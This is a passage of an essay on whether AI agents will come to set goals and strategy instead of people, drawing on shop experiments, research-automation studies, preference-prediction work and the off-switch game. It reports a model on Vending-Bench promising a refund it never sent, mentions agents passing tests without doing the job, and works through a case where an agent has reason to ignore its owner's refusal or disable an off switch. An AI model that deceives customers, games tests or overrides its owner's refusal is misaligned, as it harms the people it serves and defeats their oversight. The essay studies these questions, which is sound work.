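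Such a team would still decide what the program is for, but it would know only about the behaviour it had tested. A test order could confirm that the bakery's page takes payments without revealing that it stores card numbers in an unprotected file. The team would also need to hide some tests from the agents, which might otherwise write code that passed the tests without doing the job. Choosing good tests would then be the team's main way of directing the work. If an agent wrote the tests too, the team would decide little except the program's purpose.

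### Who supplies the ideas at AI companies?

The companies that build agents use them heavily, but people there still choose most of the important ideas. iXBT reported that OpenAI's specialists told the company that the key ideas behind two recent models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, came mainly from people. Researchers in safety and in post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves, credited people with all the main ideas. Researchers on the earlier stage had developed some solutions with Codex, and one of them credited the agent with important ideas. These are people's recollections of who thought of what, which can be unreliable after weeks of discussion with an agent.

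METR reached a similar conclusion about Anthropic after an 11-week investigation. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, human researchers remained in control, and much of the acceleration from AI came from using models as research assistants. METR also saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". For now, researchers at these companies mostly still set the agenda and delegate the work. But a researcher running 16 agents could choose every main idea behind an experiment and still not see most of the decisions made in carrying it out.

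## Can AI choose projects and strategies better than people?

Researchers at AI companies may still supply most of the main ideas because they choose better than their agents, or only because they haven't let the agents choose. Comparing the results of people's and agents' choices can help settle which explanation is right. If the bakery's second branch loses money for five years, opening it was probably a bad choice for an owner who wanted a secure income.

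### Choosing what to sell

In 2025, in an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic let a Claude model known as Claudius run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers online, while people filled the shelves. The shop lost money. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, Claudius began selling metal cubes for less than they cost. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind.

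Claudius was good at finding suppliers, even for odd requests, but bad at choosing what to sell and what to charge. It gave discounts to almost anyone who asked.

In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave Claudius better tools and added an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, to set targets and stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The shop mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic credited the tools and simple rules, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price, more than the chief executive. That isn't surprising, since both AIs came from the same family of models and were too eager to please, and adding a manager doesn't help much if it has the same weakness as the worker.

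Andon Labs, which worked with Anthropic on the shop, also runs a simulation called Vending-Bench. A model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a simulated year, and its score is the money it has at the end. On the version that Andon Labs released in November 2025, the best model at first finished with about $5,500. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000, so the models were improving quickly but still fell far short of that. Opus 4.6 also raised its score by promising a customer a refund and never sending it, a tactic few owners would choose.

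These tests cover only part of choosing an agenda. As with Luna's shop, someone had already decided that there should be a business and what kind it should be.

### Research with a score

AI has done much better at choosing what to try in research, at least when a computer can score the results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten faults to correct in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief).

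Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way to retrain the faulty model, trained it for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. It then posted the result for the other four to read and tried again.

The score used several tests of the same fault. For each test, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the new method had closed:

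(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 had closed half the gap to 1.0. The combined score was the geometric mean of the test results, which multiplies them together and takes a root. This meant an agent couldn't do well by improving on one test and ignoring the others. If a method closed 60% of the gap on two tests and none on a third, an ordinary average would be 40%, but the geometric mean would be zero.

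For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years of experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities.

This doesn't show that the agents started with better ideas. The researchers submitted an idea without seeing any results, while the agents' best method was the highest scorer out of roughly 150. Even if all 150 had been equally good and their scores had differed only by luck, the highest scorer would have looked about 2.6 standard deviations better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. But luck doesn't explain the improvements over the original model, because for all ten faults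 the top method also beat that model on a test the agents had never seen.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether human direction helped. They started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Both groups did about equally well. The agents could abandon the human idea after giving it a fair try, so a bad one would have done little harm. But if the researchers had known which directions were most promising, the runs that started from their ideas should have had some advantage.

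The agents were not very original. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach, which they had found in the research literature. Chen and colleagues then restricted some agents to ideas that another model judged novel. These agents scored as well or better. In a separate check of the retrained models' behaviour, however, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

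The same approach came close to matching Anthropic's full training process on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and raised its alignment score to 65%. Anthropic's process reached 72%.

People still chose the ten faults and the tests. Chen and colleagues recommend keeping this division of labour, in which people decide how to measure a fault, agents search for ways to correct it and people refine the best ones. Using an agent for the search costs about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid the researchers.

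### Research without a score

Researchers usually can't find out within an hour whether a proposal was worth pursuing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) examined whether models could judge such proposals. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety projects, and ten researchers rated them from 1 to 5. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings.

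The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and rated one at least two points above the other. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with that preference 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. None of the others did clearly better than guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

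Small differences between models mean little here, since someone guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%. But Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, and only about a quarter right on the 18 in which both answered the same question. On those 18 pairs, models tended to prefer the proposal that answered the question more directly, although they were told not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

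This would be a serious weakness in anything that sets an agenda, because the best proposal sometimes shows that people were asking the wrong question. A bakery owner who asks where to open a second branch may need to hear that supplying cafés would be better. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes a related weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra, which solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted. Better training might correct both weaknesses, and Baig and colleagues think future models could match the researchers.

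It is less clear that matching the researchers would mean choosing well. Before the discussions, and before Baig and colleagues selected the clearest cases, researchers agreed with one another on only 53% of pairs, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. They also had only about ten minutes for each proposal, including the discussion. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion, and thought the models had too few resources as well. An AI with much better judgement than these researchers would also get a low score, because it would disagree with them. To find out who was right, someone would have to carry out the projects and compare the results.

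*IdeaTaste* (2026) comes a little closer to that by comparing more than 90,000 AI proposals with researchers' papers from 2026. Six models wrote the proposals after reading the literature of four research fields up to 2025. They picked up the tasks and methods each field was working on, but rarely proposed the specific approaches that researchers went on to use. When experts rated the proposals without knowing who had written them, the AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in how likely they seemed to succeed. The experts gave their lowest ratings to AI ideas that appeared in no human paper, which suggests that these were mostly weak ideas rather than good ones that researchers had missed. However, experts can underrate an unfamiliar idea, and the human papers had the advantage of describing finished work.

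Models may also have preferences about research. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, gave models 80 pairs of possible next steps drawn from 19 machine learning papers and asked them to choose one from each pair. Some models consistently preferred a different direction than the papers' authors did, even when the order of the options changed, and different models shared some of these preferences. Trehan and Chopra don't assume the authors were right. But if thousands of research groups took advice from similar models, they might all neglect the same directions.

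### Why a poor judge can find the best idea

An agent that is bad at judging ideas can still find a good one if it can test enough of them. Suppose a researcher's idea has a 20% chance of working and an agent's has only a 2% chance. If each of them gets one attempt, the researcher is ten times as likely to succeed. But if each attempt has a chance *p* of working, the chance that at least one of *n* separate attempts works is

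1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 12 attempts, the agent is slightly more likely to succeed than the researcher with one. With 150 attempts, its chance of success is 95%. Real attempts aren't independent, because agents repeat similar ideas, which lowers the chance, and learn from their results, which raises it. The agent also has to recognise which idea worked. Chen and colleagues' tests identified it for the agent, whereas the whole task in *TASTE* was to judge without a test.

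The bakery's agent could use the same method for some of its choices. It could try dozens of prices for rye bread in a few months and keep the one that earned most, but it couldn't open 150 branches and keep the best. An AI supplier with 10,000 bakeries as customers could learn from their decisions about branches, though. If each bakery considers a second branch once in ten years, the supplier could learn from about 1,000 such decisions a year. The owners would have to let the supplier use their data, and the bakeries would have to be similar enough to compare.

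Many people say AI lacks "taste". *The Future of Taste*, by Luke Drago, defines this as an opinionated vision of what something should be, together with the judgement and conviction to choose a new direction before there is evidence that it will succeed. Drago, apparently writing in early 2025, expected people to keep this advantage longer than their other advantages because taste is hard to train. Teaching a model to choose start-ups by trial and error would require letting it found and run companies, then waiting to see which survived. That is still a good explanation of why progress might be slower here, although Drago admitted that the next model might have better taste than everyone.

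The word "taste" also covers abilities that AI already has. In *AI has taste now, too*, the blogger henryaj distinguishes craft taste, which means making something well once its purpose and audience are fixed, from editorial taste, which means choosing what is worth making or keeping. Henryaj thinks AI now has craft taste, and that only people at the top of fields such as fashion are still clearly ahead in editorial taste. Part of their skill is choosing things that most people don't yet like, while developers train models to please the average user. Even if taste remains a human strength, it could give very few people a say. If a creative director with an AI can do the work that used to take a director and three juniors, the juniors will no longer choose anything.

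### Does intelligence help with long-range strategy?

Strategy for a company or a country may be a special case, because better judgement might not help much with it. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman (2022) imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers competing against a firm run entirely by AI. They expect the first firm to keep up.

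Barak and Edelman expect AI to have a large advantage in work such as engineering, where someone can judge each product on its merits, and a much smaller one in setting strategy for the next decade. They argue that the distant future is too unpredictable for extra intelligence to help much. A sophisticated weather model easily beats a simple rule when forecasting tomorrow's rain, but for a particular day next year it can do no better than the seasonal average. The long-term results of a company's or country's decisions are similarly hard to predict because they depend on many people whose behavior is also hard to predict.

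Barak and Edelman support this with the scores of Swedish men on the army's entrance tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors scored about 1.2 above. Yet the chief executives earned three times as much. If running a large company depended mainly on quick and accurate thinking, they argue, companies would choose their leaders from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

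The same figures can support the opposite view, because scores rose with company size. Heads of companies with 10 to 24 employees scored about 0.4 standard deviations above average, and those with 25 to 249 employees scored about 0.6 above. Scores would rise this way if intelligence helped more when there was more to decide. The tests also don't measure advantages that no human has, such as being able to read every report in the company.

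Barak and Edelman's second reason concerns training. Suppose each step of a plan has a 5% chance of a mistake that ruins the whole plan. A plan with 10 steps succeeds about 60% of the time, but one with 100 steps succeeds only 0.6% of the time. A model trained only on final results would rarely complete a long plan, so it would have little to learn from. METR's time horizons of 27 hours show that developers have made more progress on this problem than the essay might have led readers to expect, but programming for 27 hours is still very different from running a company for ten years.

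A 2024 experiment at the University of Cambridge gives their view some support. GPT-4o and 344 people each ran a simulated car company. The AI did better on most measures, including profit and market share, but the game's virtual board dismissed it sooner. It had made the company very efficient in stable conditions but coped badly with sudden shocks, such as a collapse in demand during a pandemic. Because GPT-4o is an old model, the result is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how current models would perform.

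If Barak and Edelman are right that nobody can see far ahead, then a human chief executive can't either. Their argument is a reason to expect AI and people to perform about equally well, but not to expect people to do better, and a board that saw no difference in quality might choose the AI because it is cheaper and faster. A chief executive can also make a plan, watch what happens and change it, without having to predict the next ten years. An AI that can revise its plans every hour may do this better than a person, even if its long-range forecasts are no better than anyone else's.

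A small advantage could also matter a great deal over time. For example, two equally valuable companies might each make a series of large bets, where a success raises a company's value by 10% and a failure lowers it by 10%. If one company is right 55% of the time and the other is right half the time, the first would typically be worth about 50% more after 40 bets. But it would take roughly 600 bets to be reasonably sure that the first company's record wasn't luck. So an AI chief executive could help or harm a company long before anyone could tell which from its record.

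One reader of the essay pointed out that an AI would need to find only one long-range strategy that people couldn't match. Another objected to treating scientists' goals as short-term and leaders' goals as long-term, since mathematicians may pursue a programme for decades while many companies think mainly about the next quarter. If so, AI's success at research may be better evidence of how good it will be at strategy than Barak and Edelman allow.

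Barak and Edelman's argument also gives much less reason than it might seem to for expecting people to keep directing day-to-day work. They include middle managers, who make most of a company's regular choices, among the people whom AI may assist or even replace. The human chief executive in their example might not decide much either. They want AI advisers to explain each recommendation in terms that people can check, for example that selling a product at a loss would gain market share. That would help, but a chief executive who found the explanations convincing every time would be in the same position as the bakery owner who always follows the agent's advice.

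The advantage of such partnerships may not last. In chess, as Barak and Edelman note, teams of people and computers used to beat computers playing alone. But no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since chess programs made another large advance around 2017, presumably because the human partner no longer had anything to add. Business is much less predictable than chess, so the human partner may remain useful there for longer.

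### Who decides what the problem is?

Dan Shipper, who runs a media and software company of almost 30 people, expects people to keep choosing for a different reason. He argues in Every's *After Automation* (2026) that models solve problems inside a frame that someone else supplied. The frame includes the goal, what counts as part of the problem and how to tell whether the answer is good. Once AI masters one frame, people use it much more, which creates new choices that need human judgement.

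Shipper's main example is the Senior Engineer benchmark. An agent receives the code of a real product that Shipper built with AI, which kept breaking down. The agent has to recognise that the whole design is at fault and rewrite it rather than just patch the errors. Shipper grades the results against rewrites by two senior engineers, who also used AI. GPT-5.5 scored 62 out of 100 on its best run, about 30 points above Claude Opus 4.7, while human senior engineers score in the high 80s or low 90s. Shipper expected models to reach the 80s or 90s within a year.

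The score depends heavily on the instructions, which suggest a complete rewrite, point to the part of the program most likely to be causing trouble and ask which rules should hold throughout the code. Shipper thinks the score would fall almost to zero if the instructions asked the agent only to fix the recurring errors, because it would fix them one by one. Someone had to recognise that the program needed a rewrite before the agent could do well at rewriting it. Shipper finds the same hidden help in GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, where one auditing task specifies the confidence level, the figures to examine and the layout of the results.

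This is a fair criticism of many tests, including those that Chen and colleagues gave their agents. It also fits the results of *TASTE*, where the models paid too much attention to the question in front of them. But it describes what agents can do now, and Shipper also needs a reason to think that people will always be better than AI at choosing the next frame.

In Shipper's example, the choices form a series:

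1. How should the engineers rewrite the program?
2. Does it need rewriting at all, and which parts should they keep?
3. Is the product worth keeping?
4. What does the owner want from the company?

The answer to each question depends on the answer to the one below it. If the owner wants a steady income, keeping the product may be a good or a bad way to get it. If the product is worth keeping, a rewrite may or may not be a good use of the engineers' time. So the first three questions have better and worse answers, and an agent could learn to answer them. Shipper also predicts that models will eventually decide when a rewrite is needed, and that people will then move on to a choice nobody had noticed before.

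Shipper compares this to Zeno's paradox, in which Achilles can never catch a tortoise with a head start because, by the time he reaches the place where it was, it has moved on a little. In reality Achilles catches it, because the gaps shrink so quickly. Suppose AI takes two years to master one kind of choice, one year for the next, six months for the one after that, and so on. Even if the series never ended, AI would catch up after four years. If each new kind of choice took AI two years instead, people would stay ahead for as long as they kept finding new ones. Whether people stay ahead therefore depends on how quickly AI masters each new kind of choice, and Shipper's examples don't show whether that is speeding up.

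Chen and colleagues' agents can't correct a fault that nobody has learned to measure, so people currently have to notice new faults first. But Chen and colleagues propose training a model to predict which new faults the next generation of AI will have, using earlier generations as examples. If that worked, AI could practise noticing new faults and get better at it.

Shipper also reports that automation has created more work for people at Every, which has grown from four employees to around 30. For example, staff who aren't engineers now use AI to write code, which engineers have to review. The company was growing anyway and its business depends partly on enthusiasm about AI, so other firms' experience may differ. And the extra work lasts only while people are better at it. Suppose AI makes rewrites so easy that a company considers 1,000 of them instead of 10, and each needs an hour of an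 engineer's judgement. The engineers then have 1,000 hours of work, but only 50 if an agent can settle 95% of the cases.

Shipper argues that even a very advanced AI that could choose its own frames would still pursue a goal that a person had given it. Shipper makes the same point in an interview, *We Automated Everything With AI and Tripled Our Headcount*, arguing that companies build AI to do what people want, so it will always depend on people to determine what is valuable. If that is right, the series of choices does end with a person, but it ends at the fourth question. Shipper's examples of goals differ in how much they leave to the agent. Someone who asks an agent to get more visitors to a web page to buy something has already chosen a project, while asking it to find new scientific ideas leaves the whole agenda to the agent.

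Shipper's best reply is that what matters changes all the time, especially when AI is changing the world, so people will have to keep deciding. Whether the bakery owner has to decide again depends on what has changed. If the owner decides that being liked by the neighbourhood now matters more than a larger income, the agent needs to know. But if a rival opens, flour gets more expensive or a new oven goes on sale, the owner still wants the same things. The bakery needs new subgoals, and the agent may be the first to notice.

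## Will people always know best what they want?

An agent may detect a new rival before the bakery owner does, but it still has to know what the owner wants from the bakery. The economist Noah Smith thinks this will keep people in work. Smith wrote on the blog Noahpinion in May 2026 that if people will always have a comparative advantage at one thing, it is "knowing what we want". Shipper expects people to keep finding new problems for AI to solve, but Smith's argument could hold even if agents found all the problems.

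### Why Smith bets on middle managers

The future worker Smith describes resembles Bill Lumbergh, the boss in the film *Office Space* who pesters engineers about paperwork. Lumbergh couldn't do the engineers' jobs, but he keeps them working on what the company wants, if slowly and clumsily. As AI takes over the engineering, it produces large amounts of work that looks finished, and someone has to check whether it is any good. Smith expects such checking to become scarcer and better paid.

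At first, checking an AI's work mostly means finding errors, such as invented references in a scientific paper. As AI makes fewer errors, checking increasingly means asking whether the work is what the person wanted. Smith therefore sees it as much the same job as keeping an AI's goals in line with people's.

A second AI could check the first, but Smith doubts this would be enough, because the checker's aims may also differ slightly from the person's. In an experiment Smith cites, AI models screening job applicants preferred CVs they had written themselves. The researchers found ways to roughly halve this bias, but people first had to decide they didn't want it.

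This example shows what people contribute, but also how little work that might involve. People can decide once that they don't want the bias, and software can then apply the decision to millions of CVs. Smith expects people to have much more to do, because capable agents will probably develop goals of their own, and compares people to a mother who looks in every half-hour to make her brilliant son do his homework. But if developers get better at making agents do what people intend, agents will need less supervision. Smith's forecast therefore depends partly on AI staying somewhat disobedient, and people could lose day-to-day direction even to agents that obey perfectly.

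### What reason can't supply

Smith begins the essay with a line from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who wrote that reason is and ought only to be "the slave of the passions". In *Of the will and direct passions*, part of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume counted desire, aversion, hope and fear among the passions. People can learn by reasoning what is true and what causes what, but reasoning alone can't make them care. In a commentary on the book, the philosopher G. J. Mattey suggests that Hume saw inference as reason's only function.

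If Hume was right, an AI could be far more intelligent than the bakery owner and still have no better idea of what the bakery is for. But Hume's view leaves the owner's subgoals much more open to correction. Hume might want a fruit because he expects it to taste excellent, but he stops wanting it once someone convinces him that it doesn't. The owner's wish for a second branch likewise depends on a belief that the branch would make money. An agent that corrects such beliefs can change most of what the owner wants from day to day without changing any final goal.

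Hume also thought that people's desires make them predictable. We may feel free, he wrote, but "a spectator can commonly infer our actions from our motives and character". So even if a person is the only source of their desires, someone else might be better at predicting what those desires will lead them to do.

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) similarly distinguishes prediction from judgement. Prediction uses known information to fill in something unknown. Judgement, in the paper's narrow sense, means working out how much each possible outcome is worth. Software can predict how likely a card payment is to be fraudulent, but the bank also has to judge how bad it would be to approve a fraud or turn away an honest customer.

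Suppose a $500 payment has a 5% chance of being fraudulent. Approving it costs the bank $25 on average. If offending an honest customer costs $10, refusing the payment costs only $9.50 on average, so the bank should refuse. If offending the customer costs $40, refusing costs $38 and the bank should approve. The prediction is the same in both cases, but the decision depends on the bank's judgement of how much offending a customer would cost. Better prediction can also make this judgement less necessary, because a bank that knew for certain which payments were fraudulent would refuse those and approve the rest.

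Agrawal and colleagues assumed that only people can exercise judgement, which they considered reasonable because AI could not yet work out what a person values. But since this is an assumption, their model can't show that AI will never learn to exercise judgement. In a related paper, Gans and the same co-authors found that people will delegate some decisions to machines even when human input would improve those decisions.

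### How to keep a task and lose authority

Someone has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other output to do it than anyone else would. Even someone who is worse at everything can have one. Suppose the bakery needs market analyses and someone to check cake designs against the owner's taste. The agent and the owner check designs equally accurately, but the agent is faster.

| | Analyses per hour | Designs checked per hour | Analyses given up per design checked |
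|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Owner | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

The agent could check 20 designs in an hour, but it could do 100 analyses in that time. The owner would need four hours to check the same designs, and could do only four analyses in that time. The bakery therefore gets 96 more analyses if the owner does the checking, even though the agent checks four times as fast.

So the owner keeps a task, but the calculation doesn't determine who is in charge. The agent could decide which cakes to design, choose 20 for the owner to look at and use the answers however it thought best. Similarly, a professional taster at a food company may be the best person to taste the soup, but someone else decides whether to sell it. Comparative advantage would still give the owner the checking even if the agent judged the owner's taste slightly more accurately than the owner did, as long as the agent's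 time was valuable enough elsewhere.

The task may not be worth much. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* explains that people have limited time and AI has limited computing power. If another hour of the agent's work costs $1, and it can check designs for five cents each, the owner's five checks an hour are worth 25 cents. Smith (2024) argued in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that most people might have well-paid jobs even if AI became better at everything. Steve Newman replied in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* that the theory of comparative advantage relies on simplifying assumptions that break down in situations far from those it was developed for, such as a world with cheap and plentiful AI.

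In Scientific American's *AI Promises Humanity One Last Job. Helping AI Help Humanity*, Aybars Tuncdogan and Oguz Acar expect the last human job to be "human feedback provider". AI would work out how much salt to put in each mouthful of a meal, and would run experiments on people to learn what suited them. People would spend their working lives telling AI what they wanted, but wouldn't direct anything. Tuncdogan and Acar think even this job would end once a computer understood people completely.

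The computer scientist David Bau gives another reason for leaving people in charge in *The Art of Wanting* (2026), which is that they have to live with the results. He thinks an AI's wants count for no more than those of a plant growing towards the sun, which nobody consults about urban planning, however good the AI gets at identifying goals. Andy Jones of Anthropic replied, "buddy _i_ am a plant growing towards the sun", and doubted that everyone has the rich inner process of wanting that Bau describes. Bau answered that only the stakes matter, not the process. His argument defends people's formal authority better than comparative advantage does, because it would apply even if AI knew people's wishes better than they did, but it doesn't show that people would use that authority.

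### Having a wish, describing it and forecasting what will satisfy it

When a bakery owner wants the neighbourhood to like the shop, the owner is the source of that wish, and an agent can't take over that role. But describing the wish and predicting what will satisfy it are skills, and someone else may be better at them. *When AI Has Better Taste Than You* gives the example of a friend with excellent taste in music, whose taste is really an ability to predict what other people will enjoy. Smith similarly accepts in a footnote that people may know what they desire without knowing what will make them happy, as when they buy a house far from the city and end up less happy.

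In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested how well people describe what they want. They asked 267 adults in the United States to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then to write instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. One agent received the person's instructions and another received only their 13 choices. Both agents used Claude Opus 4.5. Ellis and Huang then compared each agent's choices in 13 new pairs with the person's own.

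The agent with the instructions matched 71% of the person's new choices, and the agent with the past choices matched 74%. An agent that knew nothing about the person matched 65%. Just two past choices from the more revealing questions were as useful as the instructions. When Claude wrote the instructions after seeing the person's past choices, the match rose to 73%. Words could therefore convey the preferences almost as well as the choices did, but people had trouble finding the right words.

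People also had trouble telling which agent served them better. When one agent was more accurate, 56% of people picked it, which isn't clearly better than chance. The gap between the agents was small, though, and most people have more practice describing the kind of shop they want than describing their attitude to risk. The result also doesn't mean the AI knew what people wanted better than they did, since the test treated their own choices as the right answers.

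Stated priorities can also be too vague to guide an agent. For example, a bakery's customers might ask for "proper" bread but keep buying the softest loaf. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what 1,396 people said mattered to them in an AI's answers with how they rated 29,347 answers. The participants' stated priorities did little to predict which concrete features they rated highly.

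### How well can AI predict one person's answers?

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the most encouraging results for AI, and the researchers have since updated the work with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. They also answered surveys, which they repeated two weeks later. The researchers then asked the model to predict each person's answers to survey questions it hadn't seen them answer.

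| How the prediction was made | Share of answers correct |
|---|---|
| Always giving the sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| From age, gender, politics and similar facts | 60.4% |
| From the interview | 69.4% |
| From the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| From both, using a smaller model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| From the person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% |

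People contradicted themselves on about a fifth of the questions, so a forecast could hardly have scored 100%. With the interview and survey answers, Claude's score was about two-thirds of the way from what guessing the most common answer would score to the rate at which people's own answers were consistent. Less information would have worked nearly as well, since forecasts based on a random fifth of the interview still scored 67.1%.

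Claude did much worse at predicting what people would do with real money. In five economic games that tested traits such as generosity and trust, its forecasts were no more accurate than predicting the average choice for everyone. The interviews and surveys didn't help. Claude also expected people to be more rational than they were. This matters for an agent with a budget, which has to know what people will sacrifice as well as what opinions they hold.

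*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gives more reason for doubt. Peng and colleagues used people's answers to over 500 questions to build digital twins, which are AI models that each imitate a particular person. They then compared the twins' answers with the people's own in 19 new studies, on questions such as whether they would share a certain article. The average correlation was only 0.20. On a different measure of accuracy, the twins scored 74.8%, but twins built from only 14 basic facts about each person scored within a fraction of a point of that, and random answers scored 62.9%.

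Twins built from the same data had looked much better on earlier questions. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) puts their accuracy at 71.7%, or about 88% of people's own consistency. Such figures can sound impressive even when a twin has learned little about what makes a person different from others. Park and colleagues found that this was less of a problem with richer information and a newer model, whose answers matched the real person more often than they matched a generic simulation. But in the interviews they used, people had stated or hinted at their answers to about half the survey questions. An agent running a bakery will often have to predict how the owner would react to something the owner has never talked about.

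Sometimes nobody can ask the person what they want. Doctors treating an unconscious patient usually turn to relatives, who often predict the patient's wishes badly, according to *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. An AI might predict them better than the relatives but still much less well than the patient could. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that if the patient's emails and messages reveal their wishes, people can read them directly, and if they don't, the AI can do little more than guess from similar patients. That is a good argument for reading the messages before a single grave decision, but it applies less to a bakery agent that makes hundreds of small decisions a day, because nobody has time to review the evidence for each one.

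People's own answers also vary. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney, and repeated six of the cases over several sessions. People changed their answer to the same case between 6% and 20% of the time on average, and more often when the case was hard. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* reports that about 30% of patients unexpectedly change their wishes about end-of-life care.

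If these changes are just noise, an agent that remembers someone's past answers could state their usual view more reliably than the person does on any given day. Suppose an owner gives their usual answer 80% of the time. An agent that remembered five of the owner's answers and followed the majority would match the owner's usual view about 94% of the time. But if the owner has changed their mind, the agent will follow a view the owner no longer holds.

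### When should an agent ask?

An agent that can forecast its owner's wishes has to decide when to act on the forecast and when to ask. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this choice with a simple model in which a robot is designed to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. The robot can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the person switch the robot off.

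If the person always judges correctly, a robot that asks first never does worse than one that simply acts, because the person allows good plans and stops bad ones. If the robot thinks its plan could be either good or bad, it does better by asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that developers should make AI suitably uncertain about what people want, since an AI that is certain has less reason to accept correction. But people make mistakes. A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

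*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) describes the game with two probabilities, one for what the person prefers and one for whether they act rationally. A similar version is easy to work through. Suppose a plan is worth +10 to the bakery owner with probability *p* and −10 otherwise. Let *p* be at least one half, so that acting is at least as good as doing nothing. If the agent acts without asking, the owner can expect

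10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 10(2*p* − 1)

If the agent asks, the owner misjudges the plan at rate *r*, whether it is good or bad. The owner gains 10 by approving a good plan, loses 10 by approving a bad one and gets nothing by refusing. The expected result is

10*p*(1 − *r*) − 10(1 − *p*)*r* = 10(*p* − *r*)

Asking is better only if *p* − *r* is greater than 2*p* − 1, which means *r* must be less than 1 − *p*. Since 1 − *p* is the chance that the agent's plan is bad, the agent should ask only if the owner makes mistakes less often than it does.

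| Chance that the plan is good | Owner's error rate | Result of acting | Result of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 95% | 10% | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| 95% | 2% | 9.0 | 9.3 |

Asking an owner who is wrong 10% of the time is well worth it when the agent's plans are good 70% of the time, but makes the results slightly worse when they are good 95% of the time. In the second case, the agent would even have a reason to ignore a refusal, because a plan the owner rejected would still have a 68% chance of being good.

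As in Aghion and Tirole's model, the owner's checks are worth more when mistakes are disastrous. If a bad plan loses 100 instead of 10, the results in the second row change to 4.5 for acting and about 8 for asking. The agent also needs an accurate estimate of its own reliability. If it estimates that 95% of its plans are good when the true figure is 80%, it will act and get 6, although asking would have got 7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

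On the survey questions in Park and colleagues' study, asking people would still make sense, because the best forecasts were wrong about 25% of the time, while people contradicted their earlier answers about 20% of the time. This comparison is rough, since contradicting an earlier answer isn't the same as being wrong. An owner's error rate depends heavily on the question. The owner might be wrong 1% of the time about whether they enjoyed a cake, but 30% of the time about whether opening a branch would make their income more secure. An agent that was wrong 10% of the time about both should ask about the cake and decide about the branch, which would leave the owner deciding questions of taste but no longer setting the agenda.

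The robot in the game can learn what the person wants only from whether they press the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself. An AI trained on interviews and past choices has another source of information.

Developers don't have to let the agent make this calculation, though. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result applies only to an AI that is already trying to do what is best for the person, which is hard to achieve. It proposes altering any goal an AI is given so that the AI accepts updates to it. An owner could similarly insist on approving every plan. In the second row of the table, the owner would lose an average of 0.5 per plan by doing this, which some owners might gladly accept.

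### Wants that form while choosing

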